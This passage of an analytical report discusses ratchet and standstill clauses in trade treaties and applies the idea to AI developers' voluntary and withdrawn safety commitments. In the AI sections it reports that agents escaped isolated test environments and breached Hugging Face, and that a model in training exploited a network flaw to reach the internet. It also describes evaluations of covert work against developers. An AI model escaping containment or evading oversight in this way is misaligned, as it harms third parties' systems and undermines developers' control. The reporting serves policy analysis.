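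Egger, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *Market Access Uncertainty and Trade in Services*, express the idea as a formula. A company that does not know how much trade restrictions will cost it treats the uncertain cost as equal to a certain cost of

μ + ½hσ²

where μ is the average cost it expects, σ² is the variance (a measure of how far the cost might stray from that average), and h is the company's aversion to risk. A treaty limit rules out the worst outcomes, so it reduces both the average and the variance.

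Suppose a restriction might add 10%, 20% or 30% to a company's costs, with equal probability. The average increase is 20% and the variance is 66.7. If h, which measures the company's aversion to risk, is 0.03, the company would find this as bad as a certain increase of 21%. If a treaty caps the increase at 20%, the average falls to 16.7%, the variance to 22.2, and the equivalent certain increase to 17%. Most of this 4-point reduction comes from the lower average, so even a company that did not mind risk would value the cap.

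If the government then loosens the restriction and the cost falls to 10%, a standstill would still let it raise the cost back to 20%. A ratchet would lower the ceiling to 10% as well, so the company could plan on that figure. The two clauses set the same limit on the day the treaty takes effect, so most of the ratchet's extra value should appear after a government has loosened a restriction.

In practice, companies get less certainty than this, because a government can breach a ratchet or leave the treaty, and the published schedule does not show which relaxed rules are locked in.

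### Why a government might tie its own hands

The European Commission says a ratchet clause keeps an agreement up to date by locking in any market opening the other party later makes unilaterally. That explains why a government would want its partners to accept a ratchet, but not why it would want one for itself.

Economists Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare gave the best-known answer in *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (1998). Their model is about tariffs, but the argument also applies to the port country's ownership cap. If domestic investors expect the government to protect port operators from foreign competitors, they will invest too much in ports and too little in other businesses. When the operators later ask for protection, the political support they offer in return can compensate the government for the harm that protection does from then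 on. But nobody compensates it for the money already invested in the wrong place. The government would have done better to rule out protection from the start, and a treaty lets it do so credibly.

Not every government would want this. A government that can charge lobbies a high price for protection may prefer to keep the power to grant it.

Another, less attractive reason is that a government may want to bind its successor. A party that expects to lose the next election can loosen a restriction and leave its opponents to explain why they can't restore it. The campaigners' objection that a ratchet lets one government bind the next is strongest in this case.

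The commitment argument depends on the assumption that the government already knows the right policy and fears being talked out of it. That is reasonable when the reform loosens a cap that protects a few well-connected port owners. It is less convincing for an untried reform, which a later government might want to reverse because it turned out badly. A ratchet blocks the reversal whether the government has given in to a lobby or learned from a mistake.

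### How much trade goes with a binding promise

Most of the evidence comes from gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. Researchers can then check whether countries with stronger treaty commitments trade more than the model predicts.

The OECD study covers five service sectors from 2000 to 2014. The researchers compared the commitments in the GATS and 95 regional agreements with the restrictions that governments applied, and scored each commitment. A score of 1 means no commitment, 25 means a commitment that leaves a gap between the bound level and the applied level, 50 means a standstill at the applied level, 75 means a standstill with a ratchet, and 100 means a full commitment with no restrictions. They averaged the scores for each sector, giving market access 60% of the weight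 and national treatment 40%.

In professional services, the average score was 52 under the GATS and 69 under the regional agreements. The researchers calculate that moving from a sector's GATS average to its regional average would increase trade by 8% in professional services, 12% in telecommunications and 10% in finance. They found no significant effect for computer services or transport, although both became significant when they used a different set of trade data.

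They also looked at sales by foreign-owned subsidiaries, the business that an ownership cap restricts most directly. Stronger commitments were associated with higher sales in telecommunications, finance and transport, but not in professional or computer services. These results are less reliable because many of the sales figures were estimates.

Most pairs of countries without a regional agreement had the same score throughout the period, because their GATS commitments dated from the 1990s. The study therefore relies heavily on comparing different pairs of countries, rather than the same pair before and after a new commitment. Countries that trust each other may both trade more and make stronger commitments. The researchers tested whether high trade caused strong commitments and found no sign that it did, but they acknowledge that their data cannot prove that the commitments caused the trade.

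*The Effect of Binding Commitments on Services Trade* (Ciuriak, Dadkhah and Lysenko, 2019) reports a smaller gain. It estimates that moving from GATS commitments to those in free trade agreements increases services trade by 4.7%, by reducing uncertainty. In the paper's preferred model, trade responds 2.4 times as strongly to a cut in actual restrictions as to a comparable cut in the gap between the restrictions a government's commitments allow and those it applies.

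The largest estimates come from Egger and colleagues. They used trade data for 120 countries in 2014 and a World Bank index that rates each country's applied and bound restrictions from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed). The average gap between applied and bound restrictions was 0.24. They estimate that the uncertainty at typical gaps reduces services trade by 58% for high-income importers and 68% for other importers, and that it works like an extra cost of 12% to 14% of the value of the service.

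They then put these results into a model of the world economy and removed the gap everywhere except within Europe, where they assumed EU rules had already removed it. In the simulation, world services trade rose by 12.65% and world GDP by 0.72%. Central and South America gained most, with GDP up by nearly 1.2%.

These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Under the GATS, a country's gap is the same for all its foreign partners, so the researchers could not measure its effect by comparing one partner with another. Instead, they looked at whether countries with wide gaps bought more of their services at home than the model would predict. But some of the other reasons a country buys services at home may also make its government reluctant to sign binding commitments. The researchers controlled for the restrictions each country applies and corrected for countries choosing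 their trade agreements, but they treated the gap itself as given. They also had only one year of data, so they couldn't observe what happens when a country closes its gap.

### Do the agreements themselves make a difference?

Egger and colleagues found that services agreements outside the EU had no significant effect on trade, which seems to conflict with the OECD's results. They suggest that the commitments in many agreements go further than the GATS in some sectors and less far in others, which would leave little overall effect. Their estimate may also be too imprecise to show an effect. In the simplest version of their model, these agreements are associated with more trade. Adding measures of restrictions and gaps reduces the estimate only modestly but makes it much less certain.

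Borchert and Di Ubaldo's *Deep services trade agreements and their effect on trade and value added* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the results. As they explain in their chapter of *The Economics of Deep Trade Agreements*, they studied 143 agreements and found that having a services agreement was not in itself associated with significantly more trade. But ambitious combinations of provisions were associated with 15% to 65% more services trade, depending on the policy area, while weak combinations were associated with no detectable increase.

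Their method allows for permanent differences between pairs of countries, so the result does not simply come from close partners trading more. But governments may sign ambitious agreements when they already expect trade to grow. The effect was concentrated in heavily regulated services such as finance and business services, which makes sense if companies value protection against changes in regulation.

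These studies give fairly good support for the claim that credible commitments are associated with more trade. Their estimates of how much more vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The 4.7% and the OECD's 8% to 12% are for a move from GATS commitments to regional ones, while the 12.65% is for a scenario where every government has closed the whole gap.

### Does anyone measure the ratchet on its own?

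None of these studies isolates the effect of a ratchet from the effect of binding commitments in general.

The OECD comes closest to measuring the ratchet's effect, because it gives the ratchet a separate score. It estimates that fully binding the existing rules in professional services, with a ratchet, would increase trade by 11% over the average GATS commitment, compared with 8% for the average regional agreement. The three-point difference does not isolate the ratchet's effect, because the average regional agreement already mixes sectors with and without one, and the higher figure also assumes that no gaps remain.

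The OECD's estimates are not a reliable guide to how much trade a ratchet adds, because the researchers spread the middle scores evenly between the lowest and the highest. A standstill scores 50 and a standstill with a ratchet scores 75, which assumes that a ratchet adds as much as a standstill does. Applied directly to the move from 50 to 75, the estimates would imply 12% more trade in professional services, 27% in telecommunications and 37% in finance, though the OECD does not claim this. If the researchers had scored the ratchet at 60, the figure for professional services would be 5%. The scale also has the strange implication that moving from no commitment to one that still leaves a gap would more than double trade in professional services.

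The OECD nevertheless concludes that its results suggest the ratchet is "meaningful" as an extra layer of certainty. That may be true, but the OECD assumed it when assigning the scores and did not test it.

The OECD's scoring of later reforms does show what a ratchet could add. If a government under a standstill voluntarily loosens a rule, its score falls from 50 to 25 because it now allows more than it has promised. Foreign companies benefit from the looser rule but are less secure. With a ratchet, the reform becomes part of the commitment and the score stays at 75. A good test would therefore compare trade after similar reforms in countries with and without a ratchet.

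The experiment in Egger and colleagues is closer to a standstill than a ratchet. Every government binds its current rules at the same time, and the model doesn't cover what happens when some of them later open their markets further. Without a ratchet, each such reform would create a new gap between a government's actual rules and its bound ones, so part of the gain would presumably disappear over time.

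Borchert and Di Ubaldo estimate the effect of provisions in groups, one of which describes the structure of the agreement, including whether it uses a positive or a negative list. Since ratchets usually come with negative lists, their effect would be hard to separate from that of the list. Lee (2019) tested individual provisions for their effect on manufacturing supply chains in *Services liberalization and GVC participation*, but she chose four for which data were available, and the ratchet was not among them.

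### What a failed reform costs

An example shows why a lock might make a government cautious. The numbers are invented and leave out interest and the cost of changing the law. Suppose a country that loosens a rule gains 10 a year for ten years if the change works, and loses 15 a year if it fails. The government finds out which after one year.

If a government can reverse the change, it keeps a success for ten years and gains 100, or ends a failure after one year and loses 15. With even odds of success, the reform is worth 42.5 on average. If the change is locked, a failure lasts all ten years and loses 150, so the same reform is worth minus 25. The reform is worth trying with at least a 13% chance of success if the government can reverse it, and at least 60% if it can't.

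The lock should also make a successful opening more valuable, because foreign companies will invest more if they know it will last. Suppose the lock raises the yearly gain from 10 to 16.

| Chance of success | Reversible | Locked, gain of 10 a year | Locked, gain of 16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | −100 | −88 |
| 50% | 42.5 | −25 | 5 |
| 60% | 54 | 0 | 36 |
| 80% | 77 | 50 | 98 |

With the higher gain, the locked reform is worth trying once the chance of success reaches 48%, but the reversible one is better until the chance reaches about 69%. Above that, the country gains more from the extra investment than it loses by being unable to reverse the reform.

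A rise from 10 to 16 is a generous assumption. The OECD's highest estimate for moving from GATS to regional commitments is 12% more trade. If the lock raised the yearly gain by 12%, to 11.2, it would be better than reversibility only when the chance of success was above 92%. The comparison is loose because trade is not the same as national benefit, but it suggests that the lock suits reforms whose results a government can predict with confidence.

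The lock may encourage some of those reforms. At an 80% chance of success, the locked reform with the higher gain is worth 98 and the reversible one 77. If getting the reform through parliament takes political effort equivalent to 90, a government would do it only with the lock. A ratchet could therefore lead to more reforms of a familiar kind and fewer experiments, and a count of all reforms might miss the change.

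The example overstates the cost of the lock, because a government can often buy its way out. Suppose it could end the failed reform after a year by paying 40 in compensation. A failure would then cost 55 instead of 150, and the government would need only a 35% chance of success. The payment could be much smaller if few foreigners have used the loosening. The example also overstates the value of reversibility, because governments rarely learn the result within a year. If learning it took three years, a reversible reform would need a 31% chance of success instead of 13%.

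A grace period would give the government most of both benefits. Suppose the loosening locks soon after the first year, once the government knows the result. A success is then worth 10 in the first year and 16 in each of the other nine, and a failure still loses only 15. At even odds, the reform is worth 69.5 on average, more than under either of the other rules.

But investors know about the grace period too, and if they wait until the loosening locks before they invest, the government will learn nothing from the trial year. The grace period works best for reforms that some companies will use immediately, perhaps because they already operate in the country and can expand cheaply. Protecting companies that invest during the trial, as Viet Nam's transitional rule did, would help attract them, but it would also leave the government worse off if the reform failed.

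All this assumes that the government making the decision will bear the consequences. A ratchet could encourage recklessness in a government that expects to leave office within a year, because that government might care more about the announcement than about nine years of losses. It might even prefer a ratchet because the lock would constrain its political rivals.

### Are governments in fact more cautious?

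The gap between bound and applied levels is evidence that governments value their freedom. Egger and colleagues attribute it to governments' hesitance to lock in their current policies. Any WTO member could close its gap by improving its GATS commitments, without changing any law, but most have not.

But this does not show that a ratchet would stop governments from loosening. Many opened their markets further under the GATS without promising to keep them open. The GATS allowed this, so their behaviour does not show whether they would still have opened their markets further if doing so had required that promise.

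There is better evidence that officials notice the lock. Viet Nam's trade ministry warned its colleagues about generous licences, and New Zealand hurried its ban on foreign home buyers into law before the CPTPP took effect. Adlung and Mamdouh observe that standstills usually come with reservations for trial measures. This also suggests that officials notice the lock, because negotiators would not bother to protect experiments if they thought it made no difference.

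These examples show that governments adapt to a lock, but they don't show that governments open their markets less. A government can loosen through a consent procedure it controls, put the sector in Annex II, or tighten before the deadline and loosen later. In each case, the ratchet formally remains in place, but investors have less certainty than they appear to have. A study that counted only changes in the law would miss much of this adaptation.

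Even if it doesn't fear failure, a government may hold back from opening a market so that it has more to offer in the next negotiation, where it might exchange the opening for something it wants. A ratchet strengthens this incentive because it binds any new level of openness automatically. Under a standstill, the government could still offer to bind that level later.

### Rewarding an opening instead of locking it

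WTO members tried to deal with the bargaining problem by offering governments credit for liberalising voluntarily. Article XIX of the GATS requires members to decide, in the guidelines for each round of negotiations, how they will treat liberalisation that governments have carried out on their own since the previous round. Members agreed on rules for this in March 2003. A government that had opened a sector voluntarily could ask its trading partners to recognise this in bilateral talks, for instance by opening a sector of their own or dropping a request.

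Credit rules and a ratchet both apply when a government loosens a restriction, but they give it opposite incentives. Credit rules let the government ask its partners for concessions in return, while a ratchet binds it to the change and gives it nothing. Under credit rules, a ministry considering a reform would therefore have one more reason to go ahead, or at least one less reason to wait for the next round of negotiations.

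Credit for a reform is hard to get because partners already benefit from it. Their companies can use the newly opened market whether or not their governments give anything in return, and each government would rather leave the concessions to the others. A large economy could probably insist on credit by threatening to reverse the reform. A small one would find this harder, especially if it needed the foreign investment. Members also have to agree on how much the reform is worth, which is difficult when it is a change in licensing rules.

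The Doha Round did not properly test whether credit can encourage voluntary opening. The round failed and none of the services offers took effect, so a government that negotiated credit would not have received it through new commitments.

Partners would have a better reason to make concessions if the government offered to bind its reform in return. It could try the loosening first and, if it worked, promise not to reverse it in exchange for concessions. In the earlier example, this gives the same result as a grace period: a small loss if the reform fails and a larger gain if it succeeds. But here the government chooses whether to bind the reform, whereas under a grace period it is bound unless it acts in time. If it refused a fair offer to lock in the reform, partners and their companies would also have good reason to doubt that the reform would last.

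### How much caution would cancel the gain?

Ciuriak and colleagues' ratio allows a rough estimate. If closing one unit of the gap between promise and practice adds 1 to trade, removing one unit of actual restriction adds 2.4. When a government loosens by one unit under a standstill, trade gains 2.4 from the lower restriction but loses 1 because a gap has opened, for a net gain of 1.4. Under a ratchet, no gap opens, so trade gains the full 2.4.

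A ratchet would therefore lead to more trade than a standstill as long as governments still carried out at least about 58% of the loosening they would otherwise have done.

Governments could therefore become a good deal more cautious and the ratchet would still bring a net gain, which is a serious point in favour of ratchets. But the estimate assumes that companies know about the lock and trust it completely. If they trusted it only half as much, each unit of loosening would gain 1.9 instead of 2.4, and the ratchet would no longer bring a net gain once it deterred about 26% of loosening. The estimate also counts only trade, so it leaves out the harm from failed reforms that a country has to keep.

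The studies described here measure trade, so they cannot show how much a ratchet deters governments from loosening restrictions. Researchers would need to compare how often governments loosen restrictions with and without a ratchet. But countries that accept ratchets are probably more inclined to liberalise anyway, so a simple comparison could easily show that they loosen more, even if the ratchet deterred some loosening.

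RCEP may provide a better comparison. Its investment ratchet starts in 2027 for ten members, while the other five keep only a standstill. Researchers could compare how often each group loosens its listed restrictions before and after that date. The groups differ in many ways, and the ten may change their behaviour early because they know the deadline. Some of the ten, such as Viet Nam under the CPTPP, are also bound by ratchets in other treaties and would have less reason to react. But if the members facing their first investment ratchet became slower to loosen restrictions and the other five did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the lock makes governments cautious.

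## What have AI developers done beyond their written safety commitments, and what have they withdrawn?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, have both gone beyond their published safety frameworks and have also weakened them. A ratchet on over-performance would apply only to measures that the framework did not already require. It is often hard to tell whether a measure was required, because a company may apply a safeguard meant for dangerous models before it knows whether its model is dangerous.

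### Safeguards for dangers nobody had confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). These protections were designed for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model was below the danger threshold.

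It is unclear whether this went beyond Anthropic's written commitments. As Anthropic described its policy, a model needed the higher standard if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it. On that wording, the uncertainty made the protections compulsory. But Anthropic also described them as a proactive choice that the policy allowed but did not require. If the protections were compulsory, Anthropic could have lifted them under its policy after finding the model safe, whereas if they were voluntary, a strict ratchet would have kept them in place even after Anthropic had found them unnecessary.

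Anthropic kept its classifiers in place and later promised to maintain them. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This is a standstill, because the baseline is fixed. The policy also commits Anthropic to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which could mean that each improvement becomes the new minimum. If Anthropic strengthened its classifiers in 2027 and returned to the original ones in 2028, it would keep the first promise but arguably break the second.

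OpenAI has taken similar precautions under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

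The second decision led a watchdog group to allege that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required at the High level. OpenAI said it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), penalties could run into millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the allegations, though the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The watchdog would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had decided that the evidence was too thin to call the model High, so classifying a model cautiously can expose a company to additional legal claims.

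Anthropic's sabotage reports are a clearer example of a developer doing more than its written commitments required. The RSP required the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals, but only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It judged that the next such model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published the report anyway in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out the threshold had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, without any outside rule requiring it, the company made this voluntary measure part of its framework by rewriting the RSP to require regular Risk Reports, which also cover this danger.

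### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework, in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said both had added urgency to its work on safeguards.

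Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. A significant number of research projects on Astra and on cybersecurity stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

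The framework probably required some of these measures. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Holding back work on Astra until those safeguards were ready looks like compliance, or slightly early compliance. The two-week break in training other models looks more like going beyond what the framework required.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet. The company paused again, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

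Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It separately delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

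The RSP does not appear to have required either step. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not call for it.

Ratchets are poorly suited to pauses. A country that raises its ownership cap to 65% can leave it there indefinitely, but a developer that stops training for 11 days plainly does not intend to stop forever. A ratchet would make sense only if it locked in something other than the pause itself, such as the conditions for restarting.

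Pausing also sets a developer back against its competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is the company's own account, given while it was arguing for shared industry standards. Still, it is hard to see how a leading developer could stop its main training runs without losing ground.

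### What OpenAI kept after the pauses

OpenAI restarted training under stricter rules and now monitors its most capable training runs token by token (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It was also still holding back the GPT-6.1 Astra model to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, it can now stop a research model from producing further output.

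OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It would like these to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives initial guidelines and says the company is working on a framework to codify these practices.

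OpenAI may therefore write many of these measures into its published commitments. The company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said the bigger test was whether the revised framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI appeared not to have published the revision by early December. Until it does, its staff have to follow the new rules, but the company can probably drop any that the existing framework doesn't require without violating it.

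In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI has since signed with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

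This resembles the earlier example of a developer that gives outside testers four weeks instead of the promised two, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic's RSP guarantees outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain cases, such as when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information. OpenAI says its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

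| Measure | Did the safety framework require it at the time? | Could the company end it without breaking its framework? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | Arguably, because Anthropic could not rule the danger out | In 2025, if it found the model safe; now only by amending the RSP |
| "High" treatment of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex | Only if the models had reached the threshold, which was uncertain | Probably, if OpenAI reassessed the models |
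| Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | No, but Anthropic had promised it at an earlier launch | Not now, because the RSP requires Risk Reports |
| OpenAI's August pause | Probably for some work on Astra, but not for other models | Yes for other models, and it has resumed the main training |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | Probably not | Yes, and it has |
| Anthropic's pauses and six-week delay | Apparently not | Yes |
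| OpenAI's closer monitoring and offline training | Partly, for models at the Critical level | For less dangerous models, probably |
| Embedded outside evaluators | No | Yes, though it would go back on a public pledge |

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In the best-known withdrawal, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had not yet had to carry out. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy linked levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the pledge.

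Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the company could not tell clearly enough when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

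The later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security level it set out for AI models was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to act by this stage, but they had moved slowly. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

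Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports.

Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong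 safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, and delay until it can. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no significant lead and a competitor with such a model cannot show strong safety measures.

Anthropic has made another promise that works a little like most-favoured-nation treatment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to meet or exceed it. A company that does more than it promised can therefore raise what another has promised. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model to match a competitor's safeguard, and it decides for itself whether the costs are similar.

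According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments with version 3.0, and some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. Anthropic did not break the policy's own rules, because it had always kept the right to revise them, but some outsiders say its employees had told them the pledge to pause was a firm commitment. Anthropic dropped that pledge before pausing became expensive, which is when keeping it would have mattered.

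In trade terms, Anthropic lowered its bound level without immediately changing its applied level. A ratchet on over-performance would not have prevented this, because the pledge was already in the framework. Preventing it would have taken a rule against weakening the framework itself, such as a standstill. A few months later, in August, Anthropic paused some work although its policy no longer required it to. That suggests the company will still hold back for safety, but the pauses lasted weeks, while the old pledge could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

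### OpenAI's escape clause and some smaller retreats

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did the same, OpenAI made its safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. Version 2 of its framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that the company would acknowledge the change publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

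The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it seems. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little danger. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit, but it requires less of OpenAI as the rival's standards fall. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, in the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This resembles moving a sector to Annex II, because the company can still take precautions against manipulation but its framework no longer requires them.

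Anthropic has also made smaller changes that attracted less attention. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter deadline had forced teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

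Some of these changes may have been improvements. Careful tests every six months could be more useful than rushed ones every three, and a growing company has good reason to limit who sees its most sensitive information. But the timing of the insider change is uncomfortable, because Anthropic made the standard easier just before it had to meet it. A rule that blocked all three changes would have stopped Anthropic from learning from experience, but all three would probably have been allowed if Anthropic had only needed a plausible reason.

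The RSP contains a mild check on changes in practice. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This applies even if the safeguard goes beyond the rest of the policy, so Anthropic already has to disclose when it drops important extra safeguards it has described in these reports. The rule is closer to RCEP's transparency list than to a ratchet, because Anthropic may withdraw the safeguard as long as it reports the change.

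### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the most direct law on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must review it every year but may change it at any time without anyone's approval, so the law contains neither a standstill nor a ratchet. If a change is material, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

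Under SB 53, a developer whose framework promises outside testers two weeks with each model breaks the law if it gives them only one, and may have to pay up to $1 million per violation. It complies if it first rewrites the framework to promise one week and publishes its reasons in time. If it gives testers four weeks this year and two weeks next year, it has followed its framework throughout, and the law does not require it to keep giving them four.

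The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that advertises four weeks while giving two could therefore be breaking the law, even though its framework promises only two.

Both companies have written documents to address the new legal duties, separate from their existing safety policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and says in the RSP that it will address legal requirements outside that policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

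This split may have an innocent explanation, since a company that operates under several laws needs a document that addresses each of them, and a long compliance text would bury the main safety policy. But the split may also let a company promise less in the legally binding document and more in the one it can revise freely. It is uncertain whether this would work, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general could therefore argue that the RSP and the Preparedness Framework also count. The company could reply that it must follow only the framework it published to comply with the law.

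California can also use its general consumer law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He claims that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive, and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up its profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

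The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If Bonta wins on deception, developers will have to be more careful that their public statements match their practice. A developer could still end a voluntary safeguard if it also stopped claiming to have it. But cautious lawyers would have a reason to say less about safety measures that go beyond written commitments, much as the *Mobil* ruling gave regulators a reason not to record their leniency.

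The European Union goes further, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Signatories keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and record what they changed and why. They must give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

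A signatory may weaken its framework without asking permission, but the new version must still keep systemic risk at an acceptable level. This requirement can also prevent a developer from dropping a safeguard that its framework never mentioned. Suppose a developer promises testers two weeks but gives them four. It may cut the extra two weeks if they add little, but doing so could leave the risk too high if testers use that time to find dangerous flaws that nothing else would catch. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it has far more leverage than California does under SB 53.

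New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments in 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. It sets higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million. But like SB 53, it lets developers weaken their safety frameworks and does not require them to continue safety practices that go beyond their written commitments.

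## What would a ratchet on AI developers' safety practice have to say?

A limited search found no published proposal that applies the trade clause to AI developers, so the draft clause below is new and nobody has endorsed it. Some existing proposals come close, and environmental law has a similar rule.

### Existing proposals

The only explicit AI "ratchet" found for this report works in the opposite direction from a safety ratchet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips with built-in limits on what they may run, and considers a rule that these limits can "only get more permissive over time". After a major accident, governments might start with very strict limits and loosen them as they learned more about the risks. This rule is closer to a trade ratchet than a safety ratchet would be, because it stops an authority from tightening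 its restrictions on others.

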